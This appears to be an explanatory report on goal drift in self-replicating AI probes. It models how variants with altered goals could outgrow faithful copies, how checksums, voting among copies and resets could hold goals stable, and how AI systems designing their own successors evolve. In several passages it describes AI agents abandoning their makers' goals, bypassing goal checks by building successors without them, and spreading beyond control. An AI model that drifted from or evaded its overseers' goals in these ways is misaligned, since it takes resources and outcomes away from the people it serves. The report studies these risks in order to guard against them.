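# Goal drift and mutant goal systems in self-replicating AI agents competing for resources

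## The question and the quantities it turns on

Self-replicating probes are spacecraft that travel to another star, build copies of themselves from the material they find there and send the copies onward. Because the probes can multiply at every stop, a civilisation could in principle settle a vast region of space from a small first launch and use that region for whatever it values. This works only if the copies keep the goals of the original. Goal drift is the change in those goals from one copy or successor to the next. If a copy with changed goals multiplies faster than the copies that kept the original goals, its descendants may in time hold most of the resources and use them in ways the makers never intended.

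In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman posed a thought experiment about competition between civilisations with different goals. Two advanced civilisations, close neighbours in an otherwise empty universe, begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) turn star systems into large numbers of people with happy and interesting lives. The Locusts care only about enlarging their territory as fast as they can, and produce little welfare, or even misery. Shulman concluded that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can expand at close to top speed until they reach the farthest galaxies within range and only then turn to producing welfare. If the two sides split the universe equally and neither burned up resources in the race, the result could be half as good as a universe that the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

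Shulman's case depends on the claims that a concern for welfare adds almost nothing to a probe's mass and that an expanding universe leaves too little room for a tiny difference in speed to matter. A commenter on the post replied that it rests on three further assumptions. The first is that no mutation in the goal systems produces copies, inside the expanding wave, that drop the aim of happiness and do sufficiently better as a result. The second is that the owners of a captured system can defend it efficiently, since otherwise they must put everything they have into attack and defence to survive. The third is that somebody builds probes with a mutation-proof goal of creating happiness, although the builder gains nothing from this and a probe that only reproduces would be easier to make.

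On the builders' motives, Shulman replied that a launch takes a huge mobilisation of resources and few people would support a project to spread Locusts, whereas probes that eventually do something besides reproduce can offer their backers defence, scientific information and other things they value. The commenter doubted that anyone would ship physical resources back between the stars, but found defence and information plausible enough as motives. Mutation is a harder problem for the thought experiment, which assumes that the two civilisations start side by side and have fixed characters. If copies can mutate, the Eudaimonians can match every Locust next door and still lose to Locusts that arise among their own copies.

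### Probes, lineages and the region they can reach

Such a machine is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, define it as an entity that can construct copies of itself from the resources it finds. They also want it to be a universal constructor, able to build many things besides itself. A welfare-producing civilisation would need that ability because its probes must eventually stop copying themselves and start building places to live. They assume a self-copying payload of 30 grams, with an upper limit of 500 tons taken from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, which needed 500 years to reproduce.

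A probe of this kind needs an artificial intelligence to run it, and the most important part of that intelligence here is its goal system, which determines the outcomes it works towards. Two probes can be identical except for their goals. A lineage is an agent together with all the copies and successors descended from it. A variant is a copy or successor whose goals differ from its parent's, whether through error, learning or deliberate design. A lineage counts as welfare-producing if its goals eventually lead it to turn resources into lives that go well. The definition includes "eventually" because, on Shulman's strategy, a Eudaimonian probe behaves much as a Locust would throughout the expansion. A probe could therefore lose its concern for welfare early on without anyone noticing for a very long time.

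Worry about altered probes is older than Shulman's post. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) recounts the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 argument that a prudent civilisation would never build such machines, since a mutation might lead them to wipe out the homeworld or reproduce beyond every reasonable limit. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom they were answering, had already conceded the danger but thought that engineers could design it out. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) compares a mutated probe to a cancer and suggests that mutants could possibly abandon exploration and prey on normal probes. This work was mostly about why no alien probes have turned up here. A civilisation that wants good lives needs to know how large a share of the universe its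 faithful copies would end up with. A variant could reduce that share without attacking anyone, by reaching empty systems first.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, supplied the standard picture of how settlement proceeds. A "seed" lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows a colony there and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in untouched oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Together these unclaimed resources form the cosmic commons. The colonization front is the moving boundary between settled and unsettled space. A generation is one cycle of arriving, building and launching again, and its length is the sum of the growth time at the oasis, the time a seed needs to stop and the flight time. For example, a probe with Freitas's 500-year building time that travels ten light years at half the speed of light has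 a generation of roughly 520 years. After a thousand generations its descendants would be 10,000 light years from home, about a tenth of the way across the Milky Way.

The accelerating expansion of space limits how far probes can spread. Even a signal travelling at the speed of light will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where the galaxies are today, and calls the region within it the affectable universe. This region holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, and about three galaxies leave it every year. The reachable universe, which is the region that probes launched now could ever get to, cannot be larger than the affectable universe and is much smaller for slower probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 50% of the speed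 of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, at 80% about 762 million, and at 99% about 4.1 billion. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord describes as well supported but not settled.

### Drift and selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports that the conditions biologists and philosophers usually give for natural selection include variation, inheritance and reproduction, in a repeating cycle. Individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents in these differences, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes, so a population of probes would meet them if some copies had different goals, passed those goals on, and the goals led to faster growth.

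That last condition is causal. If one lineage of probes outgrows another because it happened to head into a region with more stars, its goals will become more common without having caused the growth, and a rerun might favour the other lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a difference in reproduction rates between variants does not by itself show whether natural selection or drift is at work. Biologists use "drift" for the part that chance plays in which kinds become common. In discussions of AI agents, and from here on in this report, "goal drift" means that the goals themselves change between parent and successor.

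Drift and selection can occur separately. Drift alone produces scattered copies with altered goals, which stay rare for a very long time if they grow no faster than their neighbours. Selection can occur without drift if the population was mixed to begin with, so perfect copying is not enough to solve the problem. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes this argument about a society of digital minds, where some are "eudaemonic" agents that keep consciousness and leisure and others aim only to multiply. It argues that stopping new mutants would achieve nothing if a few of the original members already had the second kind of goal, because those few would proliferate and eventually dominate. A civilisation that launches probes on behalf of several factions should therefore worry about the initial mix as well as what happens later.

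For a civilisation that starts out uniform, the danger is drift combined with selection. Drift produces a variant goal system, perhaps only once, and selection then spreads it.

### How fast variants overtake

In its simplest form, the combination depends on three quantities. The error rate, μ, is the chance per generation that a faithful agent leaves a variant in its place. The selection advantage, s, is the proportion by which a variant's growth per generation exceeds the faithful lineage's, so s = 0.01 means the variant grows 1% faster. The number of generations is g. Nobody has measured μ or s, because the machines do not exist. Hanson (1998), in the mailing-list message *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, found a correspondent's suggestion that pioneering replicators would mutate and spawn squatters plausible, but added that it was "not clear how much mutation there will be in such entities".

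The calculation is a two-type case of the selection-mutation model, a standard tool of evolutionary biology that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews before building a different model for AI systems. Let F be the number of faithful agents and V the number of variants. Suppose that each faithful agent leaves W successors per generation, of which a fraction μ are variants, and that each variant leaves W(1 + s) successors, all of them variants too. Then in the next generation

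F′ = W(1 − μ)F

V′ = WμF + W(1 + s)V

Dividing the lower line by the upper gives the new ratio of variants to faithful agents, R′ = (μ + (1 + s)R) / (1 − μ). When μ is tiny the denominator is practically 1, which leaves

R′ ≈ μ + (1 + s)R

Each generation, in other words, the existing ratio grows by the factor 1 + s and new errors add μ. Starting with no variants at all, the ratio is μ after one generation, μ + μ(1 + s) after two, and after g generations it is μ times the sum 1 + (1 + s) + … + (1 + s)^(g−1). That is a geometric series, and its sum gives

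R ≈ μ((1 + s)^g − 1) / s

W cancels out, so the ratio is the same whether the population doubles every generation or barely grows, as long as whatever limits growth affects both types in the same proportion.

With an error rate of one in a million and a selection advantage of 1%, the ratio after 100 generations is about 0.00017, or one variant for every 5,900 faithful agents. A civilisation that inspected its probes then might conclude that it had no problem. After 1,000 generations the ratio is about 2.1, and variants make up two thirds of the population. The table shows results for other selection advantages at the same error rate.

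| Selection advantage s | Ratio after 3 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.000003 | 0.00017 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 0.000003 | 0.00031 | about 20,000 |

The time variants take to draw level with faithful copies is more sensitive to the advantage s than to the error rate μ. With the numbers above, it takes about 926 generations. Cutting μ by a factor of a thousand, to one in a billion, cuts the ratio of variants to faithful copies at any given generation by the same factor, but only delays the crossover to about generation 1,620. Doubling s to 2%, at the original error rate, brings it forward to about generation 500. If the process runs long enough, even very good copying only delays the takeover, and the length of the delay depends on s.

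The Price equation, which Harris derives, also gives the point at which selection takes over from drift. It splits the change in any average trait from one generation to the next into a selection term and a mutation term. For the variants' share of the population, while that share is still small, the mutation term is about μ and the selection term is about s times the share. In the example, the two are equal when one agent in 10,000 is a variant, which happens after about 70 generations. From then on, existing variants contribute more growth than new errors do. Even if every faithful agent copied itself perfectly from generation 70 onward, variants would still be about as numerous as faithful agents by generation 1,000.

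The long-run ratio of variants to faithful agents depends on the sign of s. If variants grow more slowly, the ratio levels off at about μ divided by the size of their disadvantage. With a 1% disadvantage and the same error rate, that is one in 10,000. If the two grow equally fast, the ratio rises by μ each generation, and variants need about a million generations to become as numerous as faithful agents. *Mutation frequencies in a birth-death branching process* (2017), a mathematical study of dividing cells, finds the same pattern: slower mutants settle into a constant ratio with the original type, while equally fast or faster ones eventually dominate. So μ in the formula should count only errors that leave a working probe with a real advantage. A damaged copy that cannot build anything is not a threat, and neither is a variant whose altered goals still lead it to create good lives.

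The single number μ also combines different ways of going wrong. *The Site Frequency Spectrum in an Exponentially Growing Population with Selection* (2026), which uses the same two types to model cells acquiring mutations, distinguishes mutations during cell division from those between divisions. Similarly, a probe could make a faulty copy, or its own goals could shift during centuries of building or flight. Long generations help the faithful lineage because there are fewer of them, but they also give each agent more time to change. The formula assumes that variants never revert. Bostrom notes that the original values could survive occasional defections if an equally large flow ran the other way, but he gives no reason to expect one. In machines, an accidental return to one exact set of goals seems very unlikely.

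The formula gives an average, which can mislead when the first launch is small. Errors in the first few generations have the longest time to compound, so rare histories with a very early error raise the average. *Genetic Composition of Supercritical Branching Populations under Power Law Mutation Rates* (2023) shows that, for this reason, the expected number of fitter mutants in a population founded by a single cell is of a higher order than the typical number. A civilisation that sends out a handful of probes would therefore usually see fewer variants than the formula predicts, and occasionally far more. With a large founding population, these chance effects average out.

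The number of generations to expect depends partly on how a civilisation chooses to spread. In Hanson's model, seeds fly short distances compared with the size of the region they settle, so generations accumulate. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could instead launch directly at distant galaxies, since a longer flight requires little beyond a longer wait, and that two or three stages of replication would then be enough to colonise every reachable star. Sandberg (2018) concludes in *Space races* that selection can have much influence over many short hops but not over a few long ones. After three generations, even a variant that grew twice as fast as the faithful agents would make up only seven per million. Still, if each of 4.1 billion galaxies went to a single agent, variants would hold nearly 29,000 of them.

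Faithful agents can survive even when the ratio R is high. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. In the first, the fitter agents gradually obtain what the others own, until the others run out of resources and disappear. In the second, the less fit agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the whole. R measures only fractions, so it can't be used to distinguish these outcomes. Bostrom regards even the second, milder outcome as a disaster, because of everything the eudaemonic agents could have done with the resources that went elsewhere.

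The formula ignores space, defence and policing. It assumes that every agent can grow at its full rate, regardless of location. A population that doubled each generation would need only about 270 generations to outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom points out that settlement in all directions, even at the speed of light, adds resources only in proportion to the square of the elapsed time. Most agents must therefore soon run out of room, and a variant's growth then depends on where it arises. A variant at the front has empty systems ahead of it, while one far behind the front finds its neighbours' systems already taken. Whether it can seize them depends on how many resources attack requires relative to defence. The formula has no term for such fights, or for faithful agents that inspect one another's copies and shut down the ones that have changed. Occupied space and policing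 would hold the ratio below the formula's figure, and successful attacks by variants would push it above.

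## How faithfully a goal can be copied

What engineers know about copying digital text gives a first idea of how small a probe's error rate μ could be. In the post that introduced the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, Shulman noted that computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes. Substantive mutations should therefore be many orders of magnitude rarer in them than in life on Earth. If that also holds for goals, μ could be so small that a civilisation never encounters a variant.

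How faithfully a goal can be copied depends on the form it takes. A goal is easiest to copy faithfully when it is a long digital text that the rest of the probe reads and follows, because keeping the goal then means keeping the text.

### Storing, copying and checking the text

A stored bit, a single 0 or 1, can flip when a cosmic ray hits the memory. The simplest defence is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and restore each bit to the majority value. The researcher Lukas Finnveden calculated how well this would preserve a petabyte (8 million billion bits) for a billion years, if each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. The data would not survive in a single copy, since the average bit would flip more than five times. With three copies, an error becomes permanent only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day, but about a million errors would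 probably remain. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

Finnveden adds that the scheme needs a functioning civilisation to maintain it. All five copies will decay if nothing compares them, so a probe on a flight of millions of years would have to carry its own repair equipment and keep it powered.

Keeping whole copies is also inefficient. An error-correcting code adds extra digits, calculated from the text, that let a reader find and undo a limited number of errors. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that for long texts a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as one likes. The best codes now come close to the theoretical limit, according to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman. The same document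 describes a way to correct errors during computation. A machine can split a calculation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. A calculation of w steps then takes a number of operations proportional to w log w, so the overhead stays manageable even for enormous calculations.

Copying needs its own error check, such as a checksum. The parent probe uses a fixed rule to calculate a short number from the whole text and sends it with the text. The new probe repeats the calculation on the text it received, and if the two numbers differ, something changed in transmission. A 256-bit checksum has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77, so a randomly garbled text has a chance of about 10^-77 of producing the right one. Even if probes made 10^30 copies and every one was garbled, the expected number of undetected errors would be 10^30 × 10^-77, or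 about 10^-47.

Expanding across the reachable universe would require far fewer than 10^30 copies. Keith Wiley estimates in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that exploring the Milky Way would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. At that rate, exploring the 4.1 billion galaxies within range of probes launched at 99% of the speed of light would take about 4 × 10^20 replications.

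When a check fails, the parent can send the text again, or the new probe can restore it from another stored copy. If no good copy is left, the probe can refuse to start. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to keep any mutated probe from ever operating.

At these error rates, the formula's average ratio of variants to faithful agents is no longer a useful guide. An average of 10^-47 variants means that a variant will almost certainly never arise, so any selection advantage it would have makes no difference.

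A probe's goals need a checksum more than its copying machinery does. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine had a constructor, a copier, a controller, and an additional part, D, that could do other work. He expected damage to the constructor, copier or controller to leave the offspring sterile. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that a change in the description of D leaves reproduction intact and passes to the next generation. A concern for welfare belongs in D. Reproduction alone therefore eliminates probes that can no longer build, but not probes that build well and have lost their original purpose. A checksum over the whole description removes this difference, since a fault anywhere stops the probe.

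*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses the general idea as "design for nonevolvability". Von Neumann's design had to survive some mutations because he wanted to know how machines could become more complicated over time, but a builder who fears losing control wants any mutation to stop the machine from working. The book quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that error tolerance "is the root of all evolvability".

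Wiley also compares probes with living cells. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many as the replications needed to explore the galaxy, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley estimates that even with no better safeguards than biology has, the risk of a runaway mutation among the galaxy's probes would be about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk. The risk is greater for a civilisation that wants to fill every galaxy it can reach. Filling 4.1 billion galaxies takes as many replications as there are cell divisions in 41,000 human lives, and many of 41,000 people would get cancer. Probes would therefore have to copy their goals much more reliably than bodies copy cells, which they could do if the goals were plain text.

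### Faults that pass the check

The 10^-77 figure is the chance that a working checker misses a random error, but checkers can break. Suppose, for illustration, that one probe in a billion has a checker that approves everything and that one copy in a million contains an error. If the two faults are independent, an altered text gets through once in 10^15 copies. Over 4 × 10^20 replications, that makes about 400,000 altered probes. A longer checksum would not lower that number. A second checker, just as reliable and independent of the first, would cut the expected number to 0.0004.

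Independence between checkers is hard to guarantee when every probe builds them from the same blueprint. A flaw in the chip design could make both checkers fail on the same input, in every probe at once. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction assumes some independence between errors, and that no arrangement of data inside a computer can survive a meteorite strike on it. They expect large accidents to be noticeable, so an institution with copies in many places can replace the damaged one. A shared design flaw could stay hidden much longer. A checksum would never reveal a mistake in the original goal, because it only confirms that the copy matches the original.

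The calculation also assumes that errors are random. An intruder who can rewrite the goal may be able to rewrite the stored checksum as well, so that the two still match. Designers can make this harder with a digital signature, a kind of checksum that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the designers keep the key, a probe can recognise the authentic text but cannot authorise a new one. However, the probe still controls the factory that builds its successors, and it could build them without the check. Accurate copying therefore cannot prevent goal drift through deliberate redesign.

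### Keeping the meaning of the goal

A goal can also change while its text stays the same. Finnveden and colleagues write that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". They still argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to preserve complex goals without loss. They think institutions run by AGI could then pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

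One proposal is to store a goal as a mind rather than in writing, which preserves only part of what its writers meant. For example, nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. An AI mind, or a detailed computer emulation of a human brain, could answer questions about cases its makers never foresaw, especially if it had first spent a long time going over edge cases with them. This would suit a civilisation that wants to create good lives, since a good life is hard to define briefly.

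Error correction would keep an AI's stored mind intact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. Its goals would also have to stay the same. Human goals shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably in part because this flexibility was useful to our ancestors. Finnveden and colleagues think developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove such causes of change in the AI.

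An AGI's goals might drift even if they are copied without error. An agent has to learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb as it works. If its goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, error correction would prevent most drift. But human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AGI's goals are like that, learning could shift them. Goals also refer to concepts, which can change. A probe instructed to fill a galaxy with happy people might conclude, after centuries of study, that very simple programs count as people, while its stored instructions still matched their checksum.

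Their main remedy is to go back to an earlier state. When a difficult decision comes up, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original mind and asks each for a judgment. It briefs them differently because the order in which they learn the facts could sway their answers. Agents on routine tasks return to a tested state at short intervals. Agents that need long experience work under supervisors who have had less exposure to whatever might change them. The early copies also serve as a test for drift. If an early copy hears an accurate summary of what its more experienced counterpart now wants, and is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the counterpart has probably drifted.

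Voting among copies removes only random drift. If a discovery changes every copy in the same way, the vote will be unanimous but wrong by the founders' standards. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such discoveries, and in the extreme case halt philosophy or even technological progress. They concede that halting technology too early could prevent the institution from ever leaving Earth. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper on self-replicating machines for building on the Moon, proposes a similar restriction, which is to fix the machines' neural weights so that they cannot learn while they work. A probe that must handle unfamiliar star systems could hardly work under that rule.

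Preserving a goal perfectly is also dangerous if the goal is bad. Formation Research, which studies the risk of societies becoming permanently stuck, agrees that digital minds could hold their values without error, so it looks for ways to destabilise them, such as adding random noise to an AI's weights. Finnveden and colleagues also note that AI systems may have welfare that resets could harm, but they leave this problem open.

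Distance makes it harder for space probes to keep the same goal. For very complex goals, Finnveden and colleagues lean towards a central interpreter whose judgments all other agents follow, because agents that each hold their own version of the goal are more likely to end up with slightly different values. Probes in different galaxies can't consult a central interpreter, so each must carry its own, the arrangement that worries the researchers more. They still believe that colonies could stay true to the original goal if every expedition sets out with stable values, and that procedures agreed in advance could settle any differences when colonies meet. Such procedures may work for differences over method, but relying on them to settle differences over goals assumes that values have stayed stable, which is the point in question.

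Finnveden and colleagues consider the case for preserving information solid, but they are less certain that drift can be prevented because they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of it. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, apart from a possible clash with aliens. The 10^-77 figure covers only random errors in the text. The error rate for the goal as a whole could be far higher, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

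### How much fidelity selection demands

If some errors are unavoidable, natural selection might still clear them away. Manfred Eigen studied this possibility in 1971 for molecules with long genomes and found that it has a limit, now called the error threshold. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, give a simple form of it. Let Q be the probability that a copy is faithful, and σ the original's growth rate divided by the growth rate of its mutants. If every error matters, the original survives in the long run only if

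Qσ > 1

In the notation used for probes, the faithful lineage multiplies by W(1 − μ) each generation and variants multiply by W(1 + s). The faithful lineage can keep a lasting share of the population only if its factor is larger. Since Q is 1 − μ and σ is 1/(1 + s), this is Eigen's condition.

For example, if variants grow 1% more slowly than faithful agents, σ is about 1.01 and Q must be above 0.99, so the lineage can tolerate errors in just under 1% of its copies. A copy is faithful only if every bit is right, so copying a petabyte would require an error rate per bit below about one in 10^18. Takeuchi and colleagues tested their version of the threshold, which allows for harmless errors, by simulating 10,000 RNA molecules in which the fittest shape replicated ten times as fast as any other. The formula predicted that this shape would disappear at an error rate of 5% per base, and in the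 simulations it disappeared between 4.5% and 4.8%.

Eigen's threshold gives no protection against variants that grow as fast as the original, because σ is then 1 and Q, a probability, would have to be greater than 1. If variants grow faster, Q would have to be higher still. Takeuchi and colleagues assume that σ is greater than 1, but a probe that drops its concern for welfare and otherwise works normally may grow just as fast as the original.

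Such variants might still accumulate very slowly. The threshold describes where a population ends up if copying continues forever, but a civilisation has only a limited number of generations. If variants and the original agents multiply at the same rate, and one copy in 10^15 has an undetected error, variants would make up about one in a trillion agents after 1,000 generations. Accurate copying therefore protects the lineage by making errors rare, even if selection doesn't remove the variants.

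A variant can even win while reproducing more slowly. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) compares two types by their replacement rates, the number of offspring multiplied by the share that escape mutation. In one example, the original has three offspring to the mutant's two but has twice the mutation rate. When half of the original's offspring and a quarter of the mutant's are mutated, both types have a replacement rate of 1.5. At any higher mutation rate, the original dies out. A complicated goal such as creating good lives may likewise be easier to damage than a simple goal such as expansion. With good digital copying, almost no copies of either goal would be damaged, so this disadvantage would hardly matter.

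Restoring altered probes to their original goal works like what biologists call back mutation. Bull and colleagues find that with any back mutation at all, the original never strictly disappears, although a tiny amount makes little practical difference. A larger amount can keep variants rare. If checks restore a fraction ν of variants each generation, variants multiply by W(1 + s)(1 − ν), and when errors are rare, variants stay rare as long as ν is greater than about s. With a selection advantage of 1% and an error rate of one in a million, restoring 2% of variants per generation would hold them at about one in 10,000 indefinitely. This works only on variants that still submit to the check, so other agents would have to catch the rest.

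### Kowald's worn-out probes

A machine that copies its instructions accurately may still build faulty copies of itself. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that self-replicating probes will deteriorate over generations until they can no longer reproduce, and that this is why none has reached the solar system. The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, themselves contain proteins, so a badly built ribosome makes faulty proteins that go into later ribosomes. Below a critical accuracy, the errors grow until protein production collapses, which is called an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

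Kowald illustrates the consequences for probes with a toy model. Each replication reduces a probe's function by 5%, so after n generations the remaining function is S = 0.95^n. Building a new probe takes 425/(S − 0.1) years, which starts at 500 years and grows without limit as S approaches 10%. Stars are five light years apart and probes fly at 1% of the speed of light. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The expansion stops after 45 generations, 225 light years from home.

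Kowald's model assumes that probes decay as they copy themselves, so he has to explain why engineers would accept this. He expects every civilisation to face two limits. Individuals have finite lives, perhaps 1,000 years even if they abolish ageing, so they prefer projects that give results soon. Resources are also finite, and accuracy uses more of them because inspection takes time, needs extra machines and leads to more rejected parts. The probe that copies itself fastest is therefore less accurate than it would need to be to replicate for ever. Engineers might add some accuracy to reach more stars, but Kowald thinks they would always stop short of that level, since nobody would fund discoveries many thousands of years away.

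This argument concerns hardware decay, which Kowald stresses takes place "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. A failing probe would therefore still pass every checksum, and its goals would be intact, but it would be unable to act on them. Bull and colleagues use "error catastrophe" to mean one type displacing another, which they distinguish from extinction. Kowald's probes go extinct, so the civilisation loses territory without Locusts gaining it.

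Hardware faults can still affect goals. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a warning that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, "even with an unchanged blueprint". If the inherited fault is in the memory or the checker, goal copying also becomes less accurate. In Finnveden's five-copy scheme, memory chips whose bits flip ten times as often would raise the chance of a lasting error from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

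Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, answers Kowald with layers of error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations. The codes alone cannot prevent the decay Kowald describes, because it leaves the data untouched. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a blog post on self-replicating machines, treats the two tasks separately, with coding and redundancy for information, and measurement, feedback and quality testing for physical parts. A digital blueprint helps with the physical task because it is a standard that does not wear out. A probe that measures each part against the dimensions in its blueprint, and rejects the bad ones, need not pass on its parent's inaccuracies. Its measuring instruments must also stay accurate, but it can calibrate them against physical constants such as the wavelength of light from a particular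 atom, which is the same around every star.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe without the decay but argues that they would have no reason to. A civilisation that wants to fill distant galaxies with good lives would have a reason. Kowald's appeal to short lifespans is also weaker if the civilisation's members are AGIs, which need not age or die. The argument has to hold for every launch by every civilisation, because a single lineage above the critical accuracy would keep going after all the others had stopped.

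Even below that accuracy, more accurate copying lets probes spread much farther. With the other numbers in the toy model unchanged, cutting the loss per generation from 5% to 1% extends the range from 225 to about 1,150 light years, and cutting it to 0.1% extends the range to about 11,500. Fewer generations also help. At a 5% loss, a probe three generations from home would keep 86% of its function, so a civilisation that launches probes directly at distant galaxies could tolerate copying errors that would ruin one spreading from star to star.

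## Drift in agents that learn and design their successors

A probe that only copies itself can never improve on its makers' first design. Settling distant galaxies takes a very long time, so a civilisation may want its probes to learn from what they find and build successors with better minds. A checksum cannot show whether such a successor is faithful, because the parent has made it different on purpose. The parent must judge whether the new mind has the same goals as the old one, and the error rate μ becomes the chance that it judges wrongly, which could be far higher than the chance of a random copying error. For example, a probe might rewrite its mind to plan faster and replace its concept of a happy person with a quicker rule that agrees with the old concept in every case it tests. The rule might differ from the concept in cases the parent never considered, and the successor might then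 fill a galaxy with something the makers would not recognise as happiness.

In April 2026 Harris published a mathematical theory of how AI systems would evolve if they designed their own successors. Harris adapted the standard biological model, in which offspring differ from their parents at random, by replacing the random changes with designed ones.

### Selection and mutation in the Price equation

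The selection and mutation terms of the Price equation have an exact form, which is the same for any trait. Let zₙ be the value of the trait in agents of type n, and let fₙ be their fitness, meaning the number of successors each of them leaves. Write f̄ for the mean fitness of the population. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ pₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors than average. The sum is the mutation term. For each type n, it subtracts the parent's trait value from the offspring's average, z′ₙ, and weights the difference by pₙ, the share of all successors that have parents of that type.

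If the trait is fitness and offspring never differ from their parents, the mutation term is zero and mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. This is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. For example, if half the probes in a population leave one successor each and the other half leave three, mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises to 2.5 in the next generation.

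Mutation can reverse this. If half the successors of the better probes turn out like the poorer ones, those successors average 2 instead of 3. They make up three quarters of the new generation, so the mutation term is −0.75 and the mean falls to 1.75. The mean falls even though selection favours the better probes, because their offspring lose the advantage faster than selection spreads it.

In living things, most mutations are harmful, so selection usually acts against them. But if variants with altered goals grow faster than the agents that keep the original goals, mutation and selection both reduce the share of agents with the original goals.

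### Fast but careless copiers

As in Bull and colleagues' example, a type that reproduces more slowly can win if mutation damages fewer of its offspring. Harris describes a similar effect, "survival of the flattest", in which designs on a broad, low peak of fitness outcompete designs on a tall, narrow one. The peaks are on a map where each point is a possible design and the height of the ground is its fitness. Offspring of a design at the top of a narrow peak tend to land on the slopes, where they reproduce badly, while offspring of a design on a broad peak mostly land nearly as high as their parent. Experiments on the evolution of viruses have confirmed the effect.

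When both the peak and the mutations follow bell curves, a population's long-run growth per generation is

f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the height of the peak and d is the number of independent ways in which a design can vary. The quantity ν is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the square of the width of the peak. With ten ways to vary and mutations a hundredth as large as the peak is wide, a population keeps about 95% of its maximum growth. With mutations ten times as large, it keeps about 61%. A careless copier that makes errors of the larger size would therefore need a maximum growth rate about 57% higher than a careful copier's just to keep up.

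This penalty may reassure a civilisation that fears losing the race to hasty replicators, but it applies only to errors that make a probe reproduce less well. A probe that loses only its concern for welfare reproduces as well as before. Survival of the flattest favours designs that tolerate many changes without losing fitness, and some of those changes could be to a probe's goals.

The formula also assumes that a mutation is as likely as its reverse. Harris considers that reasonable for DNA but inappropriate for AI systems that design their descendants. A probe that looks for improvements favors some changes over their reverse.

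### A tree of programs

Harris therefore replaces the map with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. The number of different programs that could fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so designers would almost never return to a program they had left, and the tree omits that possibility.

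In this model, humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. Humans cannot choose what successor a program proposes, which depends on the program and the computer that runs it.

Fitness does not necessarily rise on such a tree. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor that is less fit than itself. Mean fitness falls towards zero, and selection cannot prevent this because there is never more than one type to choose from. Harris says an intelligent machine might build inferior successors because a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

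In the long run, a program's success depends on how well its descendants design their own descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the expected size of a program's lineage after t generations, the lineage exponent is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows. It equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average fitness. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, while a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.5 has an exponent of 2.5. Both have an arithmetic mean fitness of 2.5, but after 20 generations the uneven lineage has about a million members and the steady one about 91 million.

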